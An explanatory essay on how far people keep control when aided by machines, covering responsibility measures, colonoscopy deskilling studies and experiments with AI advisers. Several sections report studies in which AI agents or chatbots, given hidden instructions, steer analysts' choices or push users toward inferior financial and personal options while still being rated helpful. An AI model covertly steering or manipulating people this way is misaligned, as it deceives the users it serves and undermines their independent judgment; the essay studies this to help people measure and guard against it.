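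### Students as quality inspectors

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the predictions in two experiments. In the first, 60 students, mostly from engineering, acted as factory inspectors. Each item was a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed the machine's classification. After each decision, the students learned whether they had been right.

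The researchers controlled how well the students could do alone by changing how much the lengths overlapped. Half the students had a hard version of the task and half an easier one. Each student judged 100 items with a weak machine and 100 with a good one, and the first 50 in each set were practice.

In the second experiment, 30 other students did the hard version with two machines that both had a d′ of 2.3. One was the good machine from before. The other had a much lower cutoff, so it flagged nearly all the defective items but also 65% of the intact ones. Its verdicts were right only about 61% of the time.

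The table shows the accuracy each side could achieve alone, and then the person's share. The last column shows how students rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Student alone | Machine alone | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 69% | 69% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| First | 69% | 87% | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| First | 87% | 69% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
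| First | 87% | 87% | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |
| Second | 69% | 87% | 0.12 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Second | 69% | 61% | 0.73 | 0.85 | 4.2 |

The model ranked the six conditions in almost the right order, and the correlation between the predicted and measured shares was 0.98. This is good evidence of predictive validity, because Douer and Meyer calculated the predictions from the task settings and did not fit them to the students' behaviour.

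But a correlation can be high even if the predictions are consistently too low. The measured share was on average 0.16 above the predicted share, and more than 0.3 above it when the machine was much better than the student. A straight line fitted to the six results gives a measured share of about 0.37 where the model predicts zero. If a regulator required a share of at least 0.2, the weaker students working with the good machine would meet the requirement by their measured share but not by their predicted share.

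Douer and Meyer conclude that the weaker students overestimated their own ability. The students' two cutoffs were only about half as far apart as they should have been. Someone using the students' average cutoffs would overrule the good machine about ten times in 100, and would be right about four of those times and wrong about six. The students therefore had more influence than is optimal under the model, but they were worse at detecting defects than the machine would have been alone.

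Douer and Meyer call the result with the low-cutoff machine non-intuitive, since the students relied less on a machine that was much better than they were at telling the two kinds of item apart. The result is less surprising given that the machine's verdicts were less accurate than the students could be alone. The cutoff matters to anyone setting a threshold, because the same underlying detector can leave an ideal person with a share of 0.12 or 0.73, depending on where its designers put the cutoff.

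A low threshold would also be hard to enforce. A student who never overruled the machine in the 50 scored items had a share of 0, and a single override would have raised it to about 0.12. An inspector would need far more than 50 decisions from each person to tell these values apart reliably.

The students' ratings of their own contribution had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured share. The questions were about how much they had used or needed the machine, so this does not show that they felt they owned the decisions. Their answers also seem to have depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on what they had contributed. When the weaker students in the first experiment worked with the good machine, they rated their contribution at 2.5 but gave an average of 4.3 to the statement that a human using it "remains responsible". People may therefore see a human as answerable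 for decisions that the machine mostly determined.

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports that people who read about a legal decision also rated the human's ownership and responsibility lower when the AI was more involved. However, the descriptions already stated how much authority the human had.

### The coin-tosser and the careful checker

A high share does not prove good control, because the formula attributes to the person all the variation that the machine's outputs do not explain, including slips and guesses. A reviewer who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a share of 1, the highest possible, but on yes-or-no questions she is right only half the time. Someone who overrules the machine at random in 10% of cases has the same share as someone who overrules it equally often because she has found its errors.

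*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on creative work with AI, draws on a distinction between being able to intervene in a system and doing so competently, for informed and justified reasons. Someone who decides by tossing a coin intervenes constantly but has no reasons. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes a measure that compares an action with an alternative and can treat a wrong decision as the outcome to avoid. By that measure, tossing a coin would look worse than following a machine that is usually right.

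A low share can be just as misleading. Suppose a machine is right in 99 of 100 cases, and a reviewer who decides every case herself, without seeing the machine's output, is right in all of them. She disagrees with the machine once, and if the two possible answers are equally common, her share is about 0.08. A clerk who approves 99 outputs unread and overrules one at random has the same share, even though he made almost none of the decisions himself.

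If a person and a machine are both good at a task, they will usually agree because both are responding to the truth, and this agreement lowers the person's computed share even if she ignores the machine. In the students' task, a person who was never wrong and never looked at the good machine's verdict would have a share of only about 0.55. Douer and Meyer state that the share approaches 1 when the person is far more sensitive than the machine, because her decisions become independent of its outputs, but this is wrong unless the machine is nearly useless.

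Entropy calculated from a log measures association, which can exist even if the machine influenced no one. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) distinguishes the uncertainty removed by observing a variable from the uncertainty removed by setting it. This distinction suggests an experiment in which researchers choose an aid's advice at random. The clerk's decisions would follow the random advice, but the careful checker's and the coin-tosser's would not, so the researchers would still need the correct answers to tell those two apart. Nobody could do this with real patients, but test cases with seeded errors are a practical substitute.

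Researchers could also record what people look at. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows mathematically that advice can make final decisions worse even when the person is perfectly rational, because it can change how much further evidence is worth the effort of collecting. The paper therefore recommends tracking how people gather information as well as what they choose. Such records would help to distinguish people who check the AI's advice from people who simply accept it, although someone can open every image without thinking about what it shows.

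### Judging a single decision

Douer and Meyer partly answer both objections. The share is an average over many decisions, so an investigator cannot use it to determine what a person contributed to one particular accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two scores for single cases in which the person made the final decision.

One score measures how much of the information came from the person. The investigator works out three sets of probabilities, based on the machine's output alone, the person's own evidence alone, and the best combination of the two. The score is:

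(distance from combined to machine alone) / (distance from combined to machine alone + distance from combined to person alone)

If the person's evidence and the machine's output imply exactly the same probabilities, the score is 0.5. A checker whose evidence matches the machine's output therefore no longer scores near zero just for agreeing with it.

The other score, *reasonability*, compares the expected value of the person's action with that of the best available action. It is 1 for the best action and close to 0 for a much worse one, so someone who decided by tossing a coin would get a low score whenever the result clearly contradicted the evidence.

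In Douer and Meyer's example, a machine signals a problem. Its output alone implies a 72% chance that the problem is real, but the person's own evidence implies a 1% chance. Combining the two optimally gives 8%. The person rejects the warning and turns out to be wrong. Her information score is 0.79 and her reasonability is 1, so the decision was sensible despite the bad result.

These scores measure the evidence and the action, not how the person reached her decision. The information score is calculated as if she combined the evidence perfectly, so someone who saw the same evidence but decided by tossing a coin would also get 0.79. If the coin picked the best action, that person's reasonability would be 1 as well. An investigator would also have to reconstruct what the person saw and how strongly it supported each option, which is feasible for the length of a rectangle but much harder for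 an X-ray.

Reasonability also depends on the units the investigator uses for gains and losses. In the example, accepting the warning would have scored almost 0. Dividing every gain and loss by ten would raise that score to about 0.2, even though the decision would be the same. A threshold for reasonability would therefore be arbitrary unless everyone agreed on the units.

A case from an Israeli dairy shows why the average share cannot be used to answer questions about a single decision. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studied an alarm that signals when a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. The alarm is right 99.975% of the time. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs an average of 5,040 shekels in ruined milk and detergent, while checking an empty one costs about 750 shekels in lost production. The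 operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. Given these figures, the best policy is always to obey the alarm, even when they suspect it is false, so the ideal operator's share is zero.

The researchers then asked five employees about a hypothetical case in which an operator obeyed a false alarm and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator they surveyed thought obeying the alarm was mostly correct, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief held the operator in the scenario fully responsible. Douer and colleagues call the survey anecdotal, but they see a risk that managers will blame people for rightly trusting a machine.

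The managers may have had a better case than the zero implies. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled that container about half an hour earlier, and a full container usually lasts four hours. At the dairy's average costs, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a false alarm exceeds about 13%. The operator's 90% reliability is an average over all containers, and knowing that this one had just been filled would have been much stronger evidence. The supervisor was out of the room, but the operator could have called to ask.

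## Analysts who adopted their AI agent's randomly assigned preferences

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a trial of randomly chosen advice with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what. Such advice would be too dangerous to give doctors treating real patients, but it does not lead people into mistakes when a competent person could defend either option.

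The analysts worked with Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs code. Anthropic was studying its own product, but the results were not favorable to it. Its summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence.

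### A farm service and five coin flips

Each analyst advised a fictional farming cooperative on whether to extend a subsidised advisory service to all its farms or end it. Farms had joined voluntarily, so those that used the service may already have differed from the rest. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% before expanding the service, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI悄悄“带偏”专家*, 2026). The analysts had to submit an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

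They also had to make four analytical decisions along the way. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, gives the options for all five decisions:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
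| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

Levels adjustment compares the farms' productivity after allowing for known differences between them. Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms changed over time with how much the others did.

A separate coin flip for each analyst and each decision set which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to promote that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

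### How 86% agreement becomes a 72-point effect

Neither option was wrong, so measures that need a right answer, such as relative self-reliance, are no use here. The researchers instead measured influence by comparing the two groups that the coin created:

influence = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

Averaged over the four analytical decisions, the difference was 72 percentage points. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, and this is the same result on a different scale. Someone who ignored the agent would still match a coin flip half the time, so only agreement above 50% is evidence of influence. When the coin is fair, each point above 50% corresponds to two points of influence:

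2 × 86% − 100% = 72%

In 72 of 100 such decisions, the analyst would choose whichever option the agent favoured. In the other 28, she would choose the same option regardless, and the agent's randomly assigned preference would match her choice in 14, for a total of 86 agreements. If some analysts deliberately went against the agent, it must have swayed more than 72 of the decisions to produce the same total.

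Fifty people made four decisions each, for a total of about 200. If these decisions were independent, the margin of error would be about plus or minus ten points. It is probably somewhat wider because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, but the effect is too large to plausibly be chance (p < 0.001).

In ordinary work, an 86% acceptance rate would be much weaker evidence of the agent's influence, because the analyst and the agent might prefer the same option for the same reasons. Here a coin flip set the agent's preference, which rules out that explanation. The result also shows a weakness of the entropy share. If choices were evenly split, the share would be 0.58, even though the agent's preference determined at least 72% of the decisions.

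The agent's accuracy cannot explain the difference between the groups, since both had the same agent and both options were defensible. Accuracy may still have mattered indirectly, because an analyst who watches an agent write good code for an hour may come to trust it on questions that coding skill does not settle.

The 72-point figure was measured with an agent instructed to take sides, and an ordinary agent may argue less insistently. It would still not be neutral, since the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers assigned it no preference. According to 凤凰网, the researchers warned that many teams using the same model could reach a false consensus.

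Suppose unaided analysts would split evenly on each of the four analytical decisions. Two of them would then make the same four choices about 6% of the time. If both had agents with the same preferences and followed those preferences at the trial's 86% rate, they would make the same four choices about 33% of the time. A reader might take their agreement as independent confirmation.

### The recommendation itself

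The agent's effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but the p-value was 0.069, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Each analyst made only one recommendation, and a simple comparison of two groups of 25 has a margin of error of about 27 points. The team's own analysis may have been more precise, but the result is compatible both with no direct effect and with one about twice the 17 points observed.

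Herdağdelen and colleagues also looked at analysts who recommended a policy that their own estimate did not support. The agent's preference raised the share who did so by 23 percentage points, but this effect was not statistically significant either (p = 0.110).

The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly. By influencing how an analyst measured productivity and which farms she included, it could push her estimate above or below the board's threshold, and she might then make the matching recommendation without further prompting. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

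The 82% figure needs to be tested on new analysts. Four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, so there were only about three analysts per combination. A prediction rule fitted to so few people can easily look more accurate than it is.

The researchers registered their plan for the main analyses only after the first 17 participants had started, KIberblick reports. Registering a plan before collecting data prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The delay gives little reason to doubt the 72-point effect, which is large and comes from a simple comparison. It would have mattered more if one of the borderline results had been just significant.

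### Changing a stated view

In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side. The researchers think many analysts had no opinion at that point, so the agent was often giving them a view rather than changing one they held.

Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when their agent disagreed with them. Switching was 53 percentage points less common when the agent agreed (p < 0.001), which implies that about 7% of those analysts switched anyway. The pathology study had no comparable baseline.

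The 53-point estimate is less precise than the main result. If the agent spoke first in 77% of about 200 decisions, the analyst spoke first in at most 46. If the coin split these roughly in half, the margin of error would be about 23 points.

The two effects suggest that people who state a view first are slightly less open to influence. But they may have stated a view mainly when they felt sure, in which case asking everyone to do so would give less protection to people who are unsure. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view before giving their own, or present the best argument for each option, but the trial tested neither approach.

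Research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and nearly a third of them had worked in data analysis for two years or less.

### What the analysts reported

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Those who had always followed the agent's preference were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts.

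The figures do not quite show that the analysts were deceiving themselves. The ownership question was about the final recommendation, where the agent's direct effect was weak, whereas the 86% refers to the analytical decisions. An analyst who rates a recommendation as her own may also mean that she agrees with it and will answer for it, which could be true however she arrived at it.

It is also unsurprising that so few analysts mentioned the agent. An analyst who has to justify using yield per hectare will normally give a reason for the choice, and she has no need to say where she first heard it. But a reader of her report would have no way of knowing that another analyst, whose coin flip went the other way, was giving equally fluent reasons for yield per unit of cost.

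Self-report fails as a measure of influence for a more basic reason. Whether the agent influenced an analyst depends on what she would have chosen if it had favoured the other option, and she never saw that version of the conversation. She can remember her choice and still be wrong about why she made it, however honest or careful she is. Researchers can measure the influence only by comparing the two groups, and this gives an average, so they can't tell which analysts the agent swayed.

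People can also be influenced without acknowledging it when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price affected their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted the influence, while most of the estate agents denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment.

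### Measuring felt control in milliseconds

Psychologists have tried to measure the feeling of control without asking people about it. Their best-known method uses *intentional binding*, the tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras reported it in 2002. Volunteers pressed a key, heard a tone a quarter of a second later, and used a fast-moving clock hand to judge when each event had happened. They judged the key press to be slightly later than it was and the tone slightly earlier. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch involuntarily, they judged the twitch too early and the tone too late.

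Many researchers have since treated a shorter perceived interval as a sign of felt control. In 2012, Bruno Berberian and colleagues used this measure in a simulated flying task and found that the perceived interval shortened less as the autopilot took over more of the work. The measure would be useful for studying automation because people cannot easily adjust their answers to appear more responsible than they feel.

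Researchers dispute whether intention contributes to the shortening of the perceived time between an action and its effect. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to compare people who pressed a button with people who only watched a virtual hand press it. When both groups saw the same events with the same timing, the shortening was equally large. Suzuki's team concluded that people may perceive any cause and its effect as close together, whether or not they acted themselves. If so, the measure lacks construct validity as a test of agency. Its defenders can reply that intention may still add to the effect in other tasks, but researchers would then have to separate the contribution of intention from that of causality in each new setting.

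Intentional binding would be of little use with the analysts because it concerns intervals of a few seconds at most, and their decisions took shape over many minutes of conversation. It might measure how much control an analyst felt over the key press that approved the agent's plan, but not over the plan itself. Even a perfect measure of felt control would have the questionnaire's main limitation, because an analyst can feel fully in control of a choice that the agent's randomly assigned preference determined.

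### Eleven people without the agent

Eleven other participants did the analysis without the agent. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of their analyses (six of 11) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% (three of 50) of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, even with so few people. But the 11 were not randomly assigned. They may have been less skilled, been less motivated, or had trouble with the software, and any of these could make an analysis both slower and worse. Their results therefore do not show how much the agent improved the others' work.

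If the agent did cause most of the improvement, the analysts' work got better while they lost influence over it. A more accurate agent can remove coding mistakes, which are wrong whatever the agent favours. But the choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost has no objectively correct answer, and the agent's skill with code was no reason to let it choose. A manager who checked the finished analyses only for errors would see the improvement but miss the lost influence.

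Ma and colleagues (2026) found less favourable results in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They asked 20 professionals with varying expertise in data science to think aloud while completing a company's data-science hiring test using the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but finished less. This study compared heavier with lighter use of an agent rather than use with non-use, so it does not contradict the earlier one. It suggests that giving up influence over the work does not reliably improve it.

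### Were they simply persuaded?

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. There is a good case that they were persuaded. The agent gave honest arguments for a defensible option, and the analysts knew the statistics but were new to farming. People should change their minds when they hear a good reason, and someone who accepted that reason would probably repeat it afterwards. It may also be sensible not to spend long choosing between two acceptable options.

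The opposite option also had good arguments, and analysts who heard those instead were generally convinced by them. If analysts had compared the best case for each side, their conclusions should not have depended so heavily on which preference the agent was randomly assigned. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it, and in 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts may have responded reasonably to the one-sided case they heard.

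The analysts lost influence over the outcome without necessarily doing anything irrational. This is not automation bias in the strict sense, because the agent made no error for them to repeat. It also differs from the deference that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, in which a person sees that the system is wrong and follows it anyway. How much the loss of influence matters depends on why the cooperative hired an analyst. It got a competent estimate, but if it wanted her independent judgment as a check on the agent's, that check was weak because her estimate mostly reflected the agent's judgment.

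A persuasive human colleague might have had the same effect. The trial had no group with a human adviser, and the Greek teachers often ended up far from the fair mark when they thought a colleague had suggested the wrong mark. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) compared human and AI advisers in an online experiment where people chose between two virtual index funds. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively than an AI chatbot.

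One of the two funds was strictly better. The share of people choosing the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. No sound argument could have favoured the worse fund, so reasonable persuasion does not explain that fall. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice did not reduce its influence.

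### Advisers with a hidden objective

An experiment published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in September 2026 also gave AI advisers a worse option to promote, but kept the objective secret. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the study, by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues. The 233 participants considered everyday financial and emotional problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a close friend. Each problem had one best option and three worse ones. Participants rated the four options before and after discussing them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns.

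One adviser was neutral. Another had secret instructions to promote a particular inferior option. It earned 100 points if the user preferred that option, 50 for a different inferior option and none for the best one. A third had the same objective plus a set of established influence tactics. Compared with the neutral adviser, the two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight. If 20% of people preferred an inferior option after neutral advice, multiplying the odds by five would raise this to 56%. The actual shifts were as large as 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones.

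In Sabour's trial, unlike the analysts', the advisers' influence made decisions worse by the experimenters' own standard. The two trials are only loosely comparable, because Sabour's participants stated preferences about hypothetical problems rather than doing professional work, and the advisers had the participants' personality profiles. The 38 points in Sabour's trial also can't be compared directly with the analysts' 72, because Sabour's participants had four options and began with their own ratings.

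The influence tactics did not reliably add to the effect, so the hidden objective alone was enough. Some participants said without prompting that they suspected an ulterior motive, whereas no analyst had guessed that the agent's preferences were assigned. Most people nevertheless found the advisers helpful:

| Scenarios | Neutral adviser rated helpful | The two misaligned advisers rated helpful |
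|---|---|---|
| Financial | 97.5% | 86.8% and 78.9% |
| Emotional | 87.2% | 86.5% and 75.6% |

The ratings did contain some information, since the neutral adviser scored highest in both rows, though in the emotional scenarios one misaligned adviser came within a percentage point of it. But a company surveying its users would normally have only one adviser and no neutral one to compare it with. It would see that at least three in four users found the adviser helpful.

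## Whether doctors can still work without the aid: the colonoscopy study

The experiments with analysts and advisers measured an AI's influence on people's choices, but could not show whether the same people would have managed without it. The ability to decide unaided is a separate component of agency, and a doctor needs it if her hospital relies on her to catch an aid's mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less ready she is to take over. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents and conclude that using them for a long time erodes the skills people need to oversee them.

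Researchers cannot measure a doctor's unaided ability while the aid is running, because a good result could come from the doctor or the machine. Asking for a first answer before the advice appears only partly solves this, because the doctor knows that help is coming. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they merely expected computer support. Researchers therefore have to take the aid away, as the Polish centres in this study did on randomly chosen days.

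### Days with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. She looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The usual measure of her performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

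In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, the software switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from about three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI was introduced, to allow for the doctors getting used to it. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

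| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Not available | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. The obvious interpretation is *deskilling*, the loss of an ability through lack of use. The journal's comment on the study called it the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025).

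### What else changed that winter

The AI was switched on or off by date, and the dates were chosen at random, so doctors could not have caused the drop in the unaided rate by saving the AI for their most promising patients. But the drop is the difference between the unaided rates before and after the AI was introduced, and patients were not randomly assigned to those two periods.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists who needed an examination for other reasons. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later unaided patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the estimate.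 The researchers could not adjust for information the centres had not recorded. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, and there were no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so the researchers could not check whether doctors had started to hurry.

The detection rate on days with AI is useful but ambiguous evidence. An earlier randomised trial found that this software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the doctors' skill and the mix of patients had not changed, the rate with AI should have been about 34%. It was 25.3%, lower than the rate before the AI arrived. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. If an equally careful doctor without AI would have found one in only 22.4% of them, the software should have raised the rate to about 27%, close to the actual figure. But the same calculation works if the patients were similar and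 the doctors had become less careful both with and without the AI. The figures fit poorly with the idea that doctors became less careful only when the software was off.

The drop was also very uneven. The unaided rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The two centres that started with the highest rates also fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression to the mean easily explains why those two centres fell the most. It explains the overall drop only if the doctors as a group had an unusually good autumn in 2021, and a longer record from before the AI would have shown whether they did. The published interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every examination as independent when there were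 only a few doctors and their rates changed by very different amounts.

Budzyń and colleagues defend their short study period by arguing that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months. This is a fair reply to the worry that something other than AI changed the doctors' skills, but it also weakens the case that AI did. A loss of attention or motivation, the mechanism the researchers suggest, is more plausible over three months than the loss of an ability built over decades. "Deskilling" may therefore be the wrong word even if the AI caused the drop.

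### The letters and the reply

The letters the journal published in December 2025 focused more on the meaning of the result than on its statistics. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation, in which people practise part of a task less because a tool does it reliably, and attend to other things instead. An endoscopist with AI might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on steering the camera into blind spots. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is missing or wrong.

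That is reasonable in principle, but the Polish data show no sign of a compensating gain. The detection rate with AI was no better than the old rate without it. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found on unaided days stayed the same, which is mildly reassuring. But these were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

In another letter in the same issue, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry more about trainees. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI, as if waiting for its marks, and warn that beginners may never learn to search the bowel systematically. They recommend regular sessions with the AI off.

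In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials designed with careful attention to control conditions and the effects of time. Others have made stronger claims about the study. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, cite it as evidence of reduced vigilance and pattern recognition, neither of which it measured. Sánchez searched the literature on clinical reasoning for a review published in October 2026 and found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

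### Taking the aid away for good

The closest thing to a replication found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while they had it, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least five millimetres across.

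| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better. But the trial does not rule out a fall of up to about five points in this group, which would be nearly as large as the effect in the Polish study.

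Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, any effect might fade once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI enough to lose any skill, since it did not help them. The studies also measured different things. A decline in finding polyps smaller than five millimetres could lower the Polish rate, which included adenomas of any size, but would not appear in the Norwegian figures.

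Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in a three-year Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). Half of the examination rooms at one centre had AI, and detection in the rooms without it held steady. Doctors with high detection rates improved faster than before. An editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, such as ordinary learning, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

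Learners sometimes keep what an aid has taught them. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, a study of robot-assisted suturing, an AI showed trainees the path an expert's instruments would take. They still outperformed a control group in three sessions without the guidance. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better results from endoscopists who had trained with AI when they later worked independently, though the study included only six people. An experienced doctor whose aid does some of the looking has less to learn from it, and more skill to lose, than a beginner whose aid demonstrates a movement to practise.

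Concern about deskilling has grown faster than the evidence. Scientific American's *Early results are in—and they're not good* cites a 2026 survey in which 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. In June 2026, *Annals of Internal Medicine* published an article on whether AI is eroding clinical competence. That September, it published a position paper from the American College of Physicians that, according to epocrates, makes competence one of three ethical principles for using AI in medicine. A hospital that accepts this principle still has to find out whether its doctors are losing competence.

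### Why joint accuracy can't reveal the loss

The largest recent study of AI in colonoscopy shows how little we can learn about doctors from the results they achieve with an aid. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 330,000 examinations at US veterans' hospitals. 42 of these hospitals were chosen at random to receive AI. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 control hospitals.

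Budzyń and colleagues point out that if doctors who use AI on some days do worse on the others, earlier trials that compared the two kinds of day exaggerated AI's benefit. In the Polish data, this comparison makes AI seem to add three percentage points to the detection rate, although the rate with AI was no higher than before AI was introduced. The veterans' study helps with this problem because it compared whole hospitals. Those with AI improved on their own earlier results, so the benefit in that system was real. But Dominitz and colleagues call the effect on the doctors' own skills "undetermined", because the detection rate with AI could rise whether unaided skill had improved, stayed the same or fallen.

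Suppose a doctor alone spots 80% of the adenomas that appear on the screen and the AI spots 85%. If their misses are unrelated and she accepts every correct mark, they find 97% together. If her own rate then falls to 60%, they still find 94%. A software update that raised the AI's rate to about 93% would bring the joint figure back to 97%, and a manager who watched only that figure would see no change. But the doctor would miss twice as many adenomas whenever the AI was off.

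No one can predict the loss from the initial accuracy of the doctor and the AI either, because two doctors with the same skill and the same software may differ in how much they keep searching for themselves. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore propose that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and schedule regular practice with the AI off. They do not say how much practice is enough or how far the unaided rate can acceptably fall.

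### How to find a tipping point

To set such limits, a hospital would want to know whether unaided skill declines steadily as doctors use AI more, or holds steady up to some level of use and then drops sharply. The Polish study cannot distinguish these patterns, because its two measurements would fit either one.

Researchers would need a series of unaided results for each doctor, starting well before the doctor begins using the AI. A team average could mislead them, because if each doctor's performance dropped suddenly but in different months, the average would fall gradually.

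The researchers would also need to vary how much each doctor uses the AI. They could randomly assign doctors to have it on none, a quarter, half or three quarters of their working days, and test everyone without it every few months. The group with no AI would let them account for the effects of seasons and changing patients. If each extra quarter lowered unaided performance by about the same amount, the decline would be gradual. If performance was nearly the same in the groups with AI on half their days or fewer, but much lower in the three-quarters group, that would suggest a possible threshold, which the researchers could then test on doctors at other hospitals.

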